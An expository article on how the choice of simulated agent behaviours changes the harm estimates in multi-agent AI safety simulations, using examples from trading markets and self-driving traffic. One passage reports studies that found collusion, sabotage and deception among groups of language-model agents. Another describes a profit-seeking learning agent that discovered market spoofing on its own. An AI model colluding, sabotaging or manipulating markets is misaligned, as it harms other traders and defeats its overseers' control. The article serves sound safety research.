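# Choosing Agent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Safety Simulations

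## What a simulation assumes about its agents

A multi-agent safety simulation is a computer model of several AI systems acting in a shared setting. Researchers use it to learn whether their interactions can cause harm, and how often. The setting might be a market with several trading programs, a road junction with several self-driving cars, or a codebase that several software agents edit at once. The modeler must first decide how each simulated agent behaves. They can write rules by hand, copy behavior from records, compute what self-interested agents would do, train agents by trial and error, or have a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, choose the agent's actions. An *agent specification* is the rule, model or training procedure that determines how a simulated agent acts. The choice of specification can greatly change the estimate of harm.

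Researchers simulate interacting AI systems because testing one system at a time misses some failures. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to act together. In conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome that could be better for some of them without making the others worse off. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market. Hammond and colleagues argue that all three can happen even when each AI system is aligned, meaning that it acts on the values of the person or firm it serves, and that capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives can still produce a disaster when they interact.

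A small driving experiment in the same report shows how. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, to follow the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another to follow an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. They then put both models in the same driving scenes. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but its weakness does not explain the problem. Either convention works if everyone follows it, so testing each model only with copies of itself would have revealed little wrong. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses the term *emergent behavior* for behavior of a whole system that nobody could deduce from the behavior of its individual components.

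In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that developers tested AI systems in isolation, but that has begun to change. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) evaluates how well AI agents persuade, deceive and coerce one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage when groups of the company's Claude agents ran together. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) uses a task in which agents decide whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts. It reports that agents judged two alerts alike in isolation, but the alerts had very different outcomes once the agents interacted.

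### The parts of a simulation

A simulation of this sort has an environment, a system under test, background agents, payoffs and a harm measure.

The environment is the set of rules by which the simulated world runs. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) calls it the substrate and defines it by the possible states of the world, the observations and actions available to each agent, and a probabilistic rule that determines the next state and observations from the current state and all the agents' actions. This definition does not specify how any agent will act.

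The *system under test* is the thing whose safety the modeler wants to judge. It is often one AI agent, but it can also be a market rule or a safeguard that applies to everybody. All the other agents are *background agents*, whose behavior the modeler assumes. Smith and colleagues ran a contest for language-model agents in simulated social situations and modeled their background agents on familiar human types: the naive altruist, the stubborn player, and the conditional cooperator. They also varied the proportion of background agents. In their "resident" scenarios, most of the population follows the strategy under test and a minority follows a background strategy. In "visitor" scenarios, a newcomer with the strategy under test joins a background majority, and an agent that looks cooperative in one type of scenario can look hapless in the other.

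Payoffs measure what each agent pursues, while the harm measure covers what the modeler worries about. The two don't always move together. For example, two pricing programs can earn excellent payoffs while their customers pay too much. The harm measure also usually concerns more than the system under test. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the requirement that "the test vehicle shall not collide with pedestrians", which concerns the pedestrians as well as the car.

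### A game with two strategies

A small game with invented numbers illustrates how results depend on the agents' behavior. Two AI agents share a job, and each chooses to be Cautious or Fast. The payoffs already include the agents' own losses from accidents. The accident rate is given separately because accidents also hurt other people.

| Row agent | Column agent | Payoff to row agent | Payoff to column agent | Accident rate |
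|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| Cautious | Fast | 0 | 3 | 10% |
| Fast | Cautious | 3 | 0 | 10% |
| Fast | Fast | 2 | 2 | 20% |

A *strategy* is a complete rule for acting in every situation an agent may meet. Researchers who train agents usually call it a policy. In a long simulation, it has to cover every history of observations and actions, but here each agent acts once, so a strategy is a single choice. An agent can also randomize by using a *mixed strategy*, which assigns a probability to each of the available (or "pure") strategies, such as a one-in-four chance of choosing Fast. A *strategy profile* lists one strategy for each agent.

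Write $h(s)$ for the accident rate in the table when the agents play the pure profile $s$. If they follow a mixed profile $\sigma$, the expected accident rate is

$$H(\sigma) = \sum_{s} \sigma(s)\, h(s),$$

where $\sigma(s)$ is the probability that their separate random choices produce $s$. Suppose the row agent plays Fast with probability $p$ and the column agent with probability $q$. Then

$$H(p,q) = 0.10\,[\,p(1-q) + (1-p)q\,] + 0.20\,pq = 0.10\,(p+q).$$

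With the environment, the payoffs and the harm measure fixed, the accident rate can still be anything from 0 to 20 percent. It is 1 percent if both agents are Fast one time in twenty, and 18 percent if both are Fast nine times in ten. A *safety conclusion*, meaning a claim drawn from a simulation about whether or how often a harmful outcome occurs, in this sense depends on the strategy profile. Running the simulation more times does not remove this dependence. Ten thousand runs with the first pair of agents would put the accident rate at about 1 percent, with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, but that estimate would be badly wrong if the agents in actual use behaved like the second pair.

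Differences of this size also appear in experiments. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) devised a game in which three agents hold private resources and must together contribute a set amount to a common fund within three rounds. If the fund is short at the end of a round, a rule determines whether an agent is eliminated and which one. If it is still short after the last round, all remaining agents are eliminated. Chen compared five such rules across 228 combinations of resources and target, running the agents on seven language models, for a total of 33,924 games. The rule is the system under test, and every player is a background agent.

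One of the five rules removes the richest agent after each failed round. It was the safest rule when Google's Gemini 3 Pro played the agents, with 9 percent of them dropping out on average, and the most dangerous when Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did, with 58 percent. For the six models other than Gemini 3 Pro, the safest rule was one that removes nobody until the end. Five of those six lost almost no agents under it, while Gemini 3 Pro lost 41 percent. A designer who tested with one model and deployed with another could have picked the most dangerous rule for the deployed model.

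Chen also ran simple programmed agents, which follow the most cooperative stable plan that a rule allows but make a random mistake one time in ten. Under the rule that removes the poorest agent, the programmed agents lost 4 percent of their number and the language models lost between 15 and 71 percent. Under the rule that removes an agent at random, the programmed agents lost 79 percent and the language models lost between 9 and 40 percent. Chen offers the programmed agents as a standard of good play and says explicitly that they are not a forecast. As a forecast, their losses would have been far too low for the first rule and far too high for the second, so no simple correction would work, such as assuming that idealized agents always understate the danger.

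Some of Chen's results held for all seven models. For example, the rule that removes the poorest agent was not clearly the safest in any of the 228 combinations. This is a weaker claim than a percentage but more robust. It still comes from seven particular models playing a stylized game without communication.

### Best response, regret and equilibrium

If results depend so much on behavior, a modeler needs a reason to assume one behavior over another. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, call agent-based simulation on its own "in a sense too flexible", because some set of agent behaviors can produce almost any outcome. They use game theory to narrow the choices to what agents would do if they pursued their payoffs sensibly.

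Let $\sigma_i$ be the strategy of agent $i$, $\sigma_{-i}$ the strategies of all the others, and $u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i})$ the payoff that agent $i$ can expect. A *best response* is a strategy that earns the agent the most, given what the others do:

$$BR_i(\sigma_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\sigma_i} \; u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}).$$

*Regret* is the most an agent could gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs:

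$$\varepsilon_i(\sigma) = \max_{s_i'} \; u_i(s_i', \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}).$$

A *Nash equilibrium* is a strategy profile in which every agent has zero regret, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. Because simulations produce noisy payoffs, researchers often settle for an approximate version, an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by doing so.

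In the game above, if the column agent plays Fast one time in four, the row agent's expected payoff is $0.75 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 0 = 3$ from Cautious and $0.75 \times 3 + 0.25 \times 2 = 2.75$ from Fast. Cautious is the best response, and a row agent that plays Fast has a regret of 0.25. If the column agent plays Fast half the time, the expected payoff is 2 from Cautious and 2.5 from Fast, so Fast becomes the best response.

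That switch matters for safety estimates. Suppose the row agent is the system under test and learns to play its best response. When the background agent is Fast a quarter of the time, the system under test is Cautious and the accident rate is 2.5 percent. When the background agent is Fast half the time, the system under test is Fast and the accident rate is 15 percent. Of the 12.5-point increase, 2.5 points come from the background agent's own conduct and 10 from how the system under test adapts to it. A small error in modeling the background agents can therefore cause a large error in the predicted behavior of the system under test, even if the simulator contains a perfect copy of that system.

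Equilibrium depends only on payoffs, so a profile can leave every agent with zero regret and still have a high accident rate. A game may have more than one such profile. The definitions also assume that the modeler knows what the agents pursue and that the agents pursue it competently. Both assumptions are open to doubt for an AI system that has learned its behavior from data.

### Three kinds of safety conclusion

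How good an agent specification has to be depends on the claim it is meant to support. Corso and colleagues wrote their survey for engineers who test cars and aircraft, where the main threat to the system is a *disturbance* such as a sensor error or a pedestrian stepping out. They distinguish three tasks: finding a disturbance that makes the system fail, which they call falsification; estimating how probable failure is; and formal verification, which means proving that the system is safe under every disturbance. The same division works for multi-agent simulations if the background agents' strategies take the place of the disturbances. Let $\pi$ be the strategy of the system under test, $b$ the strategies of the background agents, and $B$ the set of all $b$ the modeler considers.

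**A failure is possible.** This claim needs one example:

$$\text{there is a } b \in B \text{ with } H(\pi, b) > 0.$$

In the invented game, a Cautious system with a Fast partner has an accident rate of 10 percent, which is enough to show that the system can have accidents, however rare Fast agents are. The modeler can make the background agent as strange or hostile as they like, provided that a real agent could act that way. If no real agent could, for example because the simulated opponent sees the system's next move before the system makes it, the failure is an artifact of the simulator and may never occur outside it. An example of a failure also doesn't show how often failures occur. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as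 the most likely or the most severe, and leave other possible failures unexplored.

**A failure has a certain frequency.** Here the modeler needs a probability distribution $D$ over background behavior, and the claim is an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{b \sim D}\,[\,H(\pi, b)\,].$$

Any estimate of risk in the technical sense used by Darius and colleagues, which combines the probability of an event with the extent of its impact, depends on a number of this type. Estimating that number requires the most realism, because the simulated agents must behave like the real ones and appear in the right proportions. Corso and colleagues let engineers build the distribution of disturbances from expert knowledge or from data, which is reasonable for gusts of wind because they don't change when a new aircraft comes into service. Other agents may change in response to a new system. A trading program, for example,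 can adjust to a new competitor, so a distribution that was accurate before the system's release can be out of date a month later, possibly because of the release itself. Hammond and colleagues add that a large population of the most advanced agents costs too much to simulate. They suggest using smaller models, fine-tuned to stand in for the larger ones within a restricted domain, but the modeler would still have to show that the smaller models behave like the originals.

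**No failure can be induced.** This is a claim about the worst case:

$$\max_{b \in B} \; H(\pi, b) = 0,$$

or, in a milder form, that the maximum stays below some tolerable level. Proportions drop out, and it no longer matters whether a given strategy is common or likely. What counts is that $B$ leaves out nothing a real opponent could do. For a system that always plays Cautious in the invented game, the accident rate is $0.10\,q$, which reaches 10 percent when the other agent is always Fast. So the strict claim is false, while the milder claim that no partner can push the rate above 10 percent is true. Two lines of the table are enough to prove it. The proof also depends on the system staying Cautious. If it learns to play best responses, a partner that is always Fast will draw it into playing Fast as well, and the rate becomes 20 percent.

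Outside toy games, nobody can list every strategy. Corso and colleagues observe that formal verification often has difficulty with large problems, and that a tester who can only feed inputs to a system and watch the outputs may need a prohibitive or even infinite number of samples to show that no failure exists. A long search that finds no failure raises confidence, but it establishes only that these particular opponents, with this much time and computing power, did not find a way to cause harm.

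## Hand-written behavior rules

The most direct way to specify an agent is to write a rule for what it does, with a few adjustable parameters. In a traffic simulator, for example, a car might brake whenever the gap ahead falls below a set distance. Economists and computer scientists have simulated financial markets with rule-based traders since at least the early 1990s, and their experiments show how the choice of rule can determine the answer to a safety question.

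Most of these simulations use a *continuous double auction*, the trading system of most major exchanges. A trader submits an order with the highest price they would pay (a *bid*) or the lowest price they would accept (an *ask*). If a compatible order is already waiting, the two traders trade at the waiting order's price. Otherwise the new order goes into the *order book*, the list of waiting orders, until another trader accepts it or its owner cancels it. The modeler has to write a rule for the price each trader names.

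### Zero-intelligence traders

*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) used traders that name random prices. If prices run from 0 to 1, a seller whose unit costs $c$ asks for a random price between $c$ and 1, and a buyer who values the unit at $v$ bids a random price between 0 and $v$. These *zero-intelligence* traders don't pursue profit, remember, or learn. Their only limit is a budget constraint, which stops them from selling below cost or buying above value.

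Gode and Sunder measured *allocative efficiency*, the share of the maximum possible gains from trade that a market achieves. They compared the random traders with human traders, who were graduate business students according to Ladley's review of this literature. With the budget constraint in place, the random traders achieved close to 100 percent efficiency. Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence.

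That conclusion depends on how Gode and Sunder's market handled waiting orders. Every trade cleared the order book by canceling them, so traders who had drawn an unattractive price could draw again. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, ran 500 simulations of 200 random traders with this rule and compared them with simulations without it. Mean efficiency was 91 percent with clearing and 50 percent without it, and even the worst run with clearing was more efficient than the best run without it. Less frequent clearing can also produce high efficiency, but an exchange that never clears its book could not rely on random traders to find most of the gains from trade.

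Later versions of the rule have more parameters. Byrd (2019), in *Explaining Agent-Based Financial Market Simulation*, describes one in which the trader first estimates what a unit is worth to it. This valuation $v$ combines a noisy observation of the asset's underlying value with a personal preference for holding one more or one fewer. The trader then draws a desired profit $R$ at random between a minimum and a maximum, and names the price

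$$p = v - R \;\text{ when buying}, \qquad p = v + R \;\text{ when selling}.$$

A further parameter, $\eta$, is the fraction of the desired profit that the trader will accept if it can trade at once. For example, a buyer that values a unit at \$99.80 and draws a desired profit of 25 cents will bid \$99.55. With $\eta = 0.5$, it settles for half that profit and accepts any ask of \$99.67 or less that is already in the book. When deciding whether to do so, the trader looks only at the best available price in the order book.

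### Traders that learn from the order book

Gjerstad and Dickhaut (1995), in *Price Formation in Double Auctions*, introduced a trader that uses recent orders to estimate whether its own order will succeed. Researchers call the generalized version *heuristic belief learning*. A buyer of this type estimates the chance that a bid at price $p$ will lead to a trade as

$$\Pr(p) = \frac{A_{\le p} + S_{\le p}}{A_{\le p} + S_{\le p} + U_{\ge p}},$$

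where $A_{\le p}$ is the number of recent asks at $p$ or lower, $S_{\le p}$ is the number of successful bids at $p$ or lower, and $U_{\ge p}$ is the number of unsuccessful bids at $p$ or higher. If cheaper bids have succeeded, this one probably will too, and if more generous bids have failed, it probably won't. The buyer then chooses the bid with the highest expected profit:

$$p^* = \arg\max_p \; (v - p)\,\Pr(p).$$

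In an example from Byrd, a buyer values a unit at \$100.20. A bid of \$99.90 would earn 30 cents but has an estimated 25 percent chance of success. A bid of \$100.00 would earn 20 cents with a 50 percent chance, and \$100.10 would earn 10 cents with a 67 percent chance. The expected profits are 7.5, 10 and 6.7 cents, so the buyer bids \$100.00.

Belief learners take every order in their record at face value, without trying to work out other traders' goals or strategies. This helps them when the orders are sincere.

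### Spoofing

*Spoofing* means trying to move a price by placing orders that one intends to cancel. A spoofer might buy some shares, place large bids that suggest strong demand, sell the shares once the price rises, and cancel the bids. The United States outlawed the practice in 2010.

Suppose a spoofer adds 200 bids at \$100.00 to the record in Byrd's example and cancels them before anyone accepts. The belief learner counts them as 200 failures. Its estimate of the chance that a bid of \$100.00 will be accepted falls from 50 percent to about 1.5 percent, and its estimate for \$99.90 falls below 1 percent. The estimate for \$100.10 stays at 67 percent because the fake bids were lower. The buyer's best bid is now \$100.10, so the spoofer has raised the price without trading.

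A zero-intelligence buyer in the same market would keep bidding $v - R$. Its formula has no term for other traders' bids, so fake ones can't change its offer. A modeler who used only zero-intelligence traders would find this kind of spoofing harmless in every run. That result follows from the formula without a simulation, and it gives no information about markets whose traders do read the order book.

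Wang and Wellman (2017), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, simulated a market with zero-intelligence traders and belief learners. They used 28 or 65 background traders and nine environments, which differed in how much the asset's underlying value fluctuated and how accurately traders could observe it. They ran each simulation with and without a spoofer, which started a tenth of the way through the session and maintained a fake order for 200 units just below the best bid. The traders' strategies, arrival times and valuations were the same in both runs, so any difference came from the fake orders. Prices rose in every environment where some traders were belief learners, but spoofing had no effect when all the traders were zero-intelligence.

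A longer paper with the same title by Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) reports the gains and losses from spoofing. In the 28-trader markets, spoofing reduced the belief learners' surplus by 184 units on average and raised the zero-intelligence traders' surplus by 19. In the 65-trader markets, the belief learners lost 238 and the zero-intelligence traders gained 40. The losses were 1 percent or less of the total gains available from trade, which were about 18,400 in the smaller market and 43,500 in the larger one. The manipulator, which bought a unit cheaply and later sold it, also gained modestly from spoofing. Its profit rose from 201.8 to 206.1 in the smaller market and from 46.3 to 50.5 in the larger one.

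The size of the effect depended on the mix of rules. The price distortion tended to grow during the session when belief learners outnumbered zero-intelligence traders, because belief learners saw one another's raised bids and raised their own further. The distortion faded when zero-intelligence traders were the majority. Wang and colleagues also gave belief learners the option of ignoring orders at one price level near the top of the book, where a spoofer gains most from placing fake orders. With that extra parameter, spoofing no longer significantly reduced the traders' total surplus.

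These experiments support the claim that a market of this kind can be manipulated if some real traders resemble belief learners. That assumption is reasonable, since the US derivatives regulator has stated that many market participants consider the relative number of bids and asks when they trade. Estimating how much damage spoofing does would also require the real proportions of each type of trader and realistic trading conditions. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in simulations that spoofing is much less profitable, and less harmful to other traders, in highly liquid markets, where traders can buy and sell easily.

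The background rules also affect what a learning system under test discovers. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, simulated a market with 500 zero-intelligence traders, 500 "value" traders that compare the price with their own valuation, and 10 fast traders that predict short-term price movements from the order book. Byrd added an agent trained by trial and error to maximize profit, with no instruction to spoof. When the agent could only buy, sell or wait, it earned about \$400 a day. When it could also place and cancel waiting orders, it learned to spoof, and with fake orders of 1,500 shares it earned about \$121,000 a day.

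With orders of that size, nine of the 10 fast traders lost an average of about \$547,000 a day each, and the one with the quickest connection to the exchange lost \$101,000. Most of this money went to the other background traders, who gained a few thousand dollars each. Byrd suggests that the fast traders had been exploiting them and no longer could. A harm measure that counted how many traders lost money would make spoofing look beneficial, since it helped about 1,000 traders and hurt 10. If Byrd had left those 10 out, there would have been no traders for fake orders to mislead, so the same agent would have had no reason to learn spoofing and would probably have appeared safe.

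### Computing time as part of the rule

A hand-written rule usually specifies what a trader does but not how long it takes to decide. In *Which Trading Agent is Best?*, Rollins and Cliff (2020) used four well-known trading algorithms to test whether this omission matters. ZIC is Gode and Sunder's budget-constrained random trader. ZIP adjusts its profit margin after successful and failed trades. GDX extends Gjerstad and Dickhaut's approach by planning ahead. AA (Adaptive Aggressive) was for years widely considered the best of the four.

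Rollins and Cliff first ran the algorithms in a simulator that pauses the market while each trader computes its response. They then built a version in which all traders compute in parallel, so prices can change while a slow trader is still calculating. Each pair of algorithms competed in 9,500 sessions, and the algorithm with the higher average profit per trader won the session.

| Pair | Wins when the market waits | Wins when traders run in parallel |
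|---|---|---|
| AA against ZIC | 7,095 to 2,405 | 7,370 to 2,130 |
| AA against ZIP | 7,581 to 1,739 | 4,383 to 5,117 |
| GDX against ZIC | 5,517 to 3,988 | 4,300 to 5,199 |
| GDX against ZIP | 6,538 to 2,962 | 2,574 to 6,926 |

Three of the four results reversed. The ranking changed from AA, GDX, ZIP, ZIC to ZIP, AA, ZIC, GDX, so GDX, a sophisticated planner, fell below ZIC, a random rule that takes one line of code. In both simulators, GDX tended to beat ZIC when GDX traders were in the minority and to lose when they were in the majority.

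Similarly, a modeler who wants to safety-test a new trading system against the toughest available competitors may choose the wrong ones if the simulator ignores computing time.

### Calibration to market statistics

Modelers can try to make hand-written rules realistic through *calibration*, which means adjusting the parameters until the simulation reproduces statistics from the real world. If $m_{\text{real}}$ is a list of real statistics and $m(\theta)$ is the same list from a simulation with parameters $\theta$, calibration looks for

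$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; d\big(m(\theta),\, m_{\text{real}}\big),$$

where $d$ measures the distance between the two lists. Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues (2019), in *Get Real*, compiled a catalog of suitable statistics for financial markets. Large price changes are more frequent than a normal distribution would predict, a pattern known as heavy tails. Periods of high volatility cluster together. Returns more than about 20 minutes apart show almost no correlation. In most stock markets, trading is heaviest at the start and end of the day.

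Vyetrenko and colleagues compared two simulated populations with data from US stocks. One had 100 zero-intelligence traders. The other had 50 zero-intelligence traders, 25 belief learners, 24 momentum traders that buy when recent prices exceed the longer-term average, and a market maker that regularly offers both to buy and to sell. Both populations produced heavy tails, although the mixed one came closer to the real data. In both, successive returns were correlated, unlike in the real data. Trading in the mixed population was lightest at the start and end of the day, when real trading is heaviest.

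A modeler studying spoofing would reach different conclusions from the two populations, because fake orders could mislead the 25 belief learners in the mixed population but no one in the other. A modeler who checked only for heavy tails could accept either population. Some market statistics may result mainly from the auction's rules, in which case they would be weak evidence of how traders behave. Records of individual behavior would help, but Vyetrenko and colleagues note that historical data identifying each trader's actions are typically not public.

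The game with Cautious and Fast agents has the same problem, because its accident rate depends only on the sum of the two agents' probabilities of choosing Fast. A recorded rate of 10 percent fits two agents that are each Fast half the time equally as well as one agent that is always Fast and another that is always Cautious. The two cases lead to different accident rates if a developer replaces one agent with a new system that is always Cautious. In the first case, the rate falls to 5 percent. In the second, it falls to zero if the new system replaces the Fast agent and stays at 10 percent if it replaces the Cautious one.

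Matching more statistics eliminates more candidate rules. The most useful statistics are those that differ between rules with different safety implications. For spoofing, a modeler would want to know how traders' bids change after a large order appears and then vanishes, which the shape of the return distribution doesn't show.

### The Lucas critique

A rule that correctly describes present behavior can still give wrong predictions about the effects of a new policy. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976 about the statistical models that governments used to forecast the effects of economic policy. Forecasters assumed that the relationships in past data would continue under a new policy. Lucas pointed out that people choose their behavior partly in response to policy, so a change in policy can alter those relationships.

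Suppose both agents in the invented game play Fast one time in three. At that frequency, Fast and Cautious have the same expected payoff, so neither agent has a reason to change, and the accident rate is 6.7 percent. A regulator then introduces a safeguard that halves the accident rate for every combination of choices. If the modeler keeps the agents' rule fixed, the simulated rate falls to 3.3 percent. But fewer accidents also raise the payoff from Fast. If the safeguard adds 1.5 to that payoff and leaves the payoff from Cautious unchanged, Fast becomes the better choice whatever the other agent does. When both agents switch to always playing Fast, the accident rate is 10 percent, higher than before the safeguard.

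Wang and colleagues allowed for this response in their market by letting traders choose among eleven rules, seven versions of zero intelligence and four of belief learning. They then looked for approximate Nash equilibria among these rules (a method covered in its own section). After the spoofer arrived, the share of traders using belief learning generally fell, but some traders kept using it in most environments, so the market could still be manipulated.

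They also tested a remedy in which the exchange hides the best few price levels on each side of the order book. This makes fake orders less effective, but it also deprives belief learners of useful information. Belief learning generally remained competitive when the exchange hid one or two levels, but the share of traders using it could fall sharply when more were hidden. In two of the three environments, traders earned more overall with one or two levels hidden than with none. In the third, where the asset's value fluctuated most, hiding even a little information did more harm than good. A simulation with fixed rules would not have shown the part of the harm caused by traders abandoning belief learning.

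This procedure only partly answers Lucas's objection. The traders can adapt, but only by choosing another rule the modeler has already written. If a new policy leads real traders to invent a different strategy, the simulation will not include it.

### The case for simple rules

Simple rules are easy to inspect. Anyone who reads the formula for a zero-intelligence trader can see that the trader ignores fake bids, and can therefore discount a claim that spoofing is harmless if it is based on simulations with such traders. The same flaw would be much harder to find in a large neural network.

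Hand-written rules also take little compute to run, so a modeler can vary the assumptions and see whether the conclusion changes. Byrd simulated 1,160 market days with a hand-written spoofer under different settings. Larger fake orders did more harm to the traders that read the order book, up to a limit. The distance of those orders from the best price made no difference within the range Byrd tried. Rollins and Cliff mention an earlier study by Cliff that covered more than 3.4 million market sessions with different mixes of traders.

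Simple rules can also isolate the effects of an institution. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, argues that simulations with simple agents show which market outcomes depend on traders' intelligence. LiCalzi and colleagues defend zero-intelligence traders in a similar way. They hold behavior fixed to compare versions of the auction, without claiming that people bid randomly. Since behavior is the same in each version, the drop in efficiency from 91 to 50 percent must come from leaving orders in the book.

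That comparison applies only to the simulated traders. A person whose offer attracted no buyers could lower the price without waiting for the exchange to cancel the order, so the clearing rule may matter much less in a human market. LiCalzi and colleagues therefore limit their claims about better auction designs to zero-intelligence traders until someone tests the designs with people.

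## Agents imitated from recorded behavior: the case of traffic

Modelers can also build background agents that imitate recorded behavior. Few markets publish what each trader did, but a car with cameras and laser sensors can record how the vehicles around it move. Driving researchers have used such recordings to build several kinds of simulated traffic, and some have tested the same self-driving software in more than one kind. These tests directly measure how much the choice of background agents matters.

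Much of this research uses nuPlan, a simulator with 1,282 hours of recorded driving from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe how it works. The system under test is a *planner*, the part of self-driving software that chooses the car's path. The simulator recreates a recorded scene, gives the planner control of one car, and scores the drive:

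$$\text{score} = \prod_i m_i \times \frac{\sum_j w_j\, q_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Each $q_j$ measures one aspect of the drive, such as progress, comfort or the time left before a possible collision, and $w_j$ is its weight. The multipliers $m_i$ penalize serious failures, and can reduce the score for the whole scene to zero if the planner causes a collision or leaves the road. Researchers usually report the average over many scenes on a scale from 0 to 100. Because the score combines safety with progress and comfort, a lower score doesn't necessarily mean more crashes.

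### Log replay

The simplest way to use a recording is *log replay*, in which every other vehicle repeats its recorded path. The traffic is as realistic as the recording until the planner does something the original driver didn't. If the planner brakes earlier, the replayed car behind may run into it, because that car's path is fixed. Fixed paths can also help the planner. A car that stopped to let the original driver turn will stop again in the replay, even if the planner approaches so late or so fast that a real driver would have kept going.

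### The Intelligent Driver Model

For traffic that reacts, nuPlan offers a hand-written rule called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, presented it in 2000 and used it to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. The rule sets a car's acceleration:

$$\text{acceleration} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^{2}, \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

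Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its desired speed, $s$ the gap to the car ahead, and $\Delta v$ the speed at which that gap is closing. The desired gap $s^*$ consists of a minimum distance $s_0$, the distance the car covers in $T$ seconds, and an extra allowance when it is catching up. The remaining parameters are the maximum acceleration $a$, the comfortable braking rate $b$, and an exponent $\delta$ that controls how acceleration decreases as the car nears its desired speed.

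Treiber and colleagues give typical values of 120 km/h for $v_0$, 1.6 seconds for $T$, 2 meters for $s_0$, 0.73 m/s² for $a$, 1.67 m/s² for $b$, and 4 for $\delta$. With these values, a car traveling at 72 km/h, 40 meters behind another at the same speed, has a desired gap of 34 meters and accelerates very slightly. If the car ahead is 18 km/h slower, the desired gap grows to 79 meters and the following car brakes at 2.2 m/s².

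The formula has no term for cars in other lanes. Treiber and colleagues deliberately limited it to a single lane because they were studying jams in which lane changes don't matter much. Lane changes matter more in city driving. Suppose a planner tries to merge 10 meters in front of the car in the example, at the same speed. The car doesn't respond until the planner's vehicle is in its lane. Then $s$ drops from 40 meters to 10, and the formula gives a braking rate of 7.8 m/s², which is an emergency stop. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov et al., 2025) describes this behavior in nuPlan, where IDM cars ignore a lane-change attempt, then brake too hard if the other car merges anyway.

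### Models trained on recorded motion

Researchers can instead train a neural network on many recorded pairs of a situation $o$ and the movement $a$ that a driver made in it. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\phi$ so that it gives the recorded movements a high probability:

$$\min_{\phi} \; -\sum_{(o,a)} \log \tau_{\phi}(a \mid o).$$

This method is called *behavioral cloning*. SMART, a widely used traffic model trained this way, predicts the next short piece of motion from a fixed vocabulary, much as a language model predicts the next word or part of a word. Hagedorn and colleagues trained a version on 150,000 nuPlan scenes. Every half second, their version takes the map and the last second of traffic and selects one of 1,024 possible movements for each vehicle.

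To build a *diffusion model*, researchers add random noise to recorded paths and train a network to remove it. The trained network can then start from pure noise and produce new paths that fit the map and the traffic so far.

Both kinds of model resemble recorded traffic more closely than IDM does. Hagedorn and colleagues report that over eight seconds, IDM cars are on average 9.6 meters from where the real cars were, compared with 0.75 meters for SMART cars. They also report a broader realism score, since a driver often has several reasonable options. The score comes from a competition run by the self-driving company Waymo and compares speeds, interactions and use of the road with recorded driving. SMART scores 0.76 and IDM scores 0.62.

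Even the broader score partly rewards copying. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh et al., 2025) describes a simulated car that continued straight and stayed on the road, but received a low score for its use of the map because the recorded driver had turned into a parking lot. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model reproduces recorded traffic, but weaker evidence that it would respond to an unfamiliar planner as a person would.

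### The same planners in IDM and SMART traffic

Hagedorn and colleagues tested 13 planners in both IDM and SMART traffic, using two sets of scenes. Val14 has 1,090 scenes of 14 types, most of them fairly easy. Test14-hard has 280 scenes, chosen by running PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner, on 100 scenes of each type and keeping the 20 on which it scored lowest. Nearly every planner scored lower in SMART traffic, but the size of the drop depended on the type of planner and the set of scenes.

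| Type of planner | Number tested | Average change on Val14 | Average change on Test14-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 2 | −2.0 | −4.5 |
| Rules combined with learning | 4 | −3.25 | −4.75 |
| Imitation of human drivers | 6 | −5.17 | −2.83 |
| Trial-and-error learning | 1 | −3 | −3 |

On Val14, the imitation-trained planners lost the most and the rule-based planners the least, but on Test14-hard the order reversed. Hagedorn and colleagues suggest that rules keep a planner stable in easy scenes but can't express the negotiation that hard scenes require. The rule-based evidence for this is thin because the average covers only two planners. One of them, PDM-Closed, lost 4 points on Val14 and only 2 on Test14-hard. The reversal comes entirely from the other, which drives by the IDM formula itself and lost nothing on Val14 but 7 points on Test14-hard.

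The planners that scored lower in SMART traffic than in IDM traffic did not all crash much more. On Val14, PDM-Closed's score for avoiding collisions fell by only 0.3 points in SMART traffic. The collision score of CaRL, the planner that learned by trial and error, rose by 0.9 even though its overall score fell by 3. Other planners did crash more, such as PlanTF, an imitation-trained planner whose collision score fell by almost 4 points.

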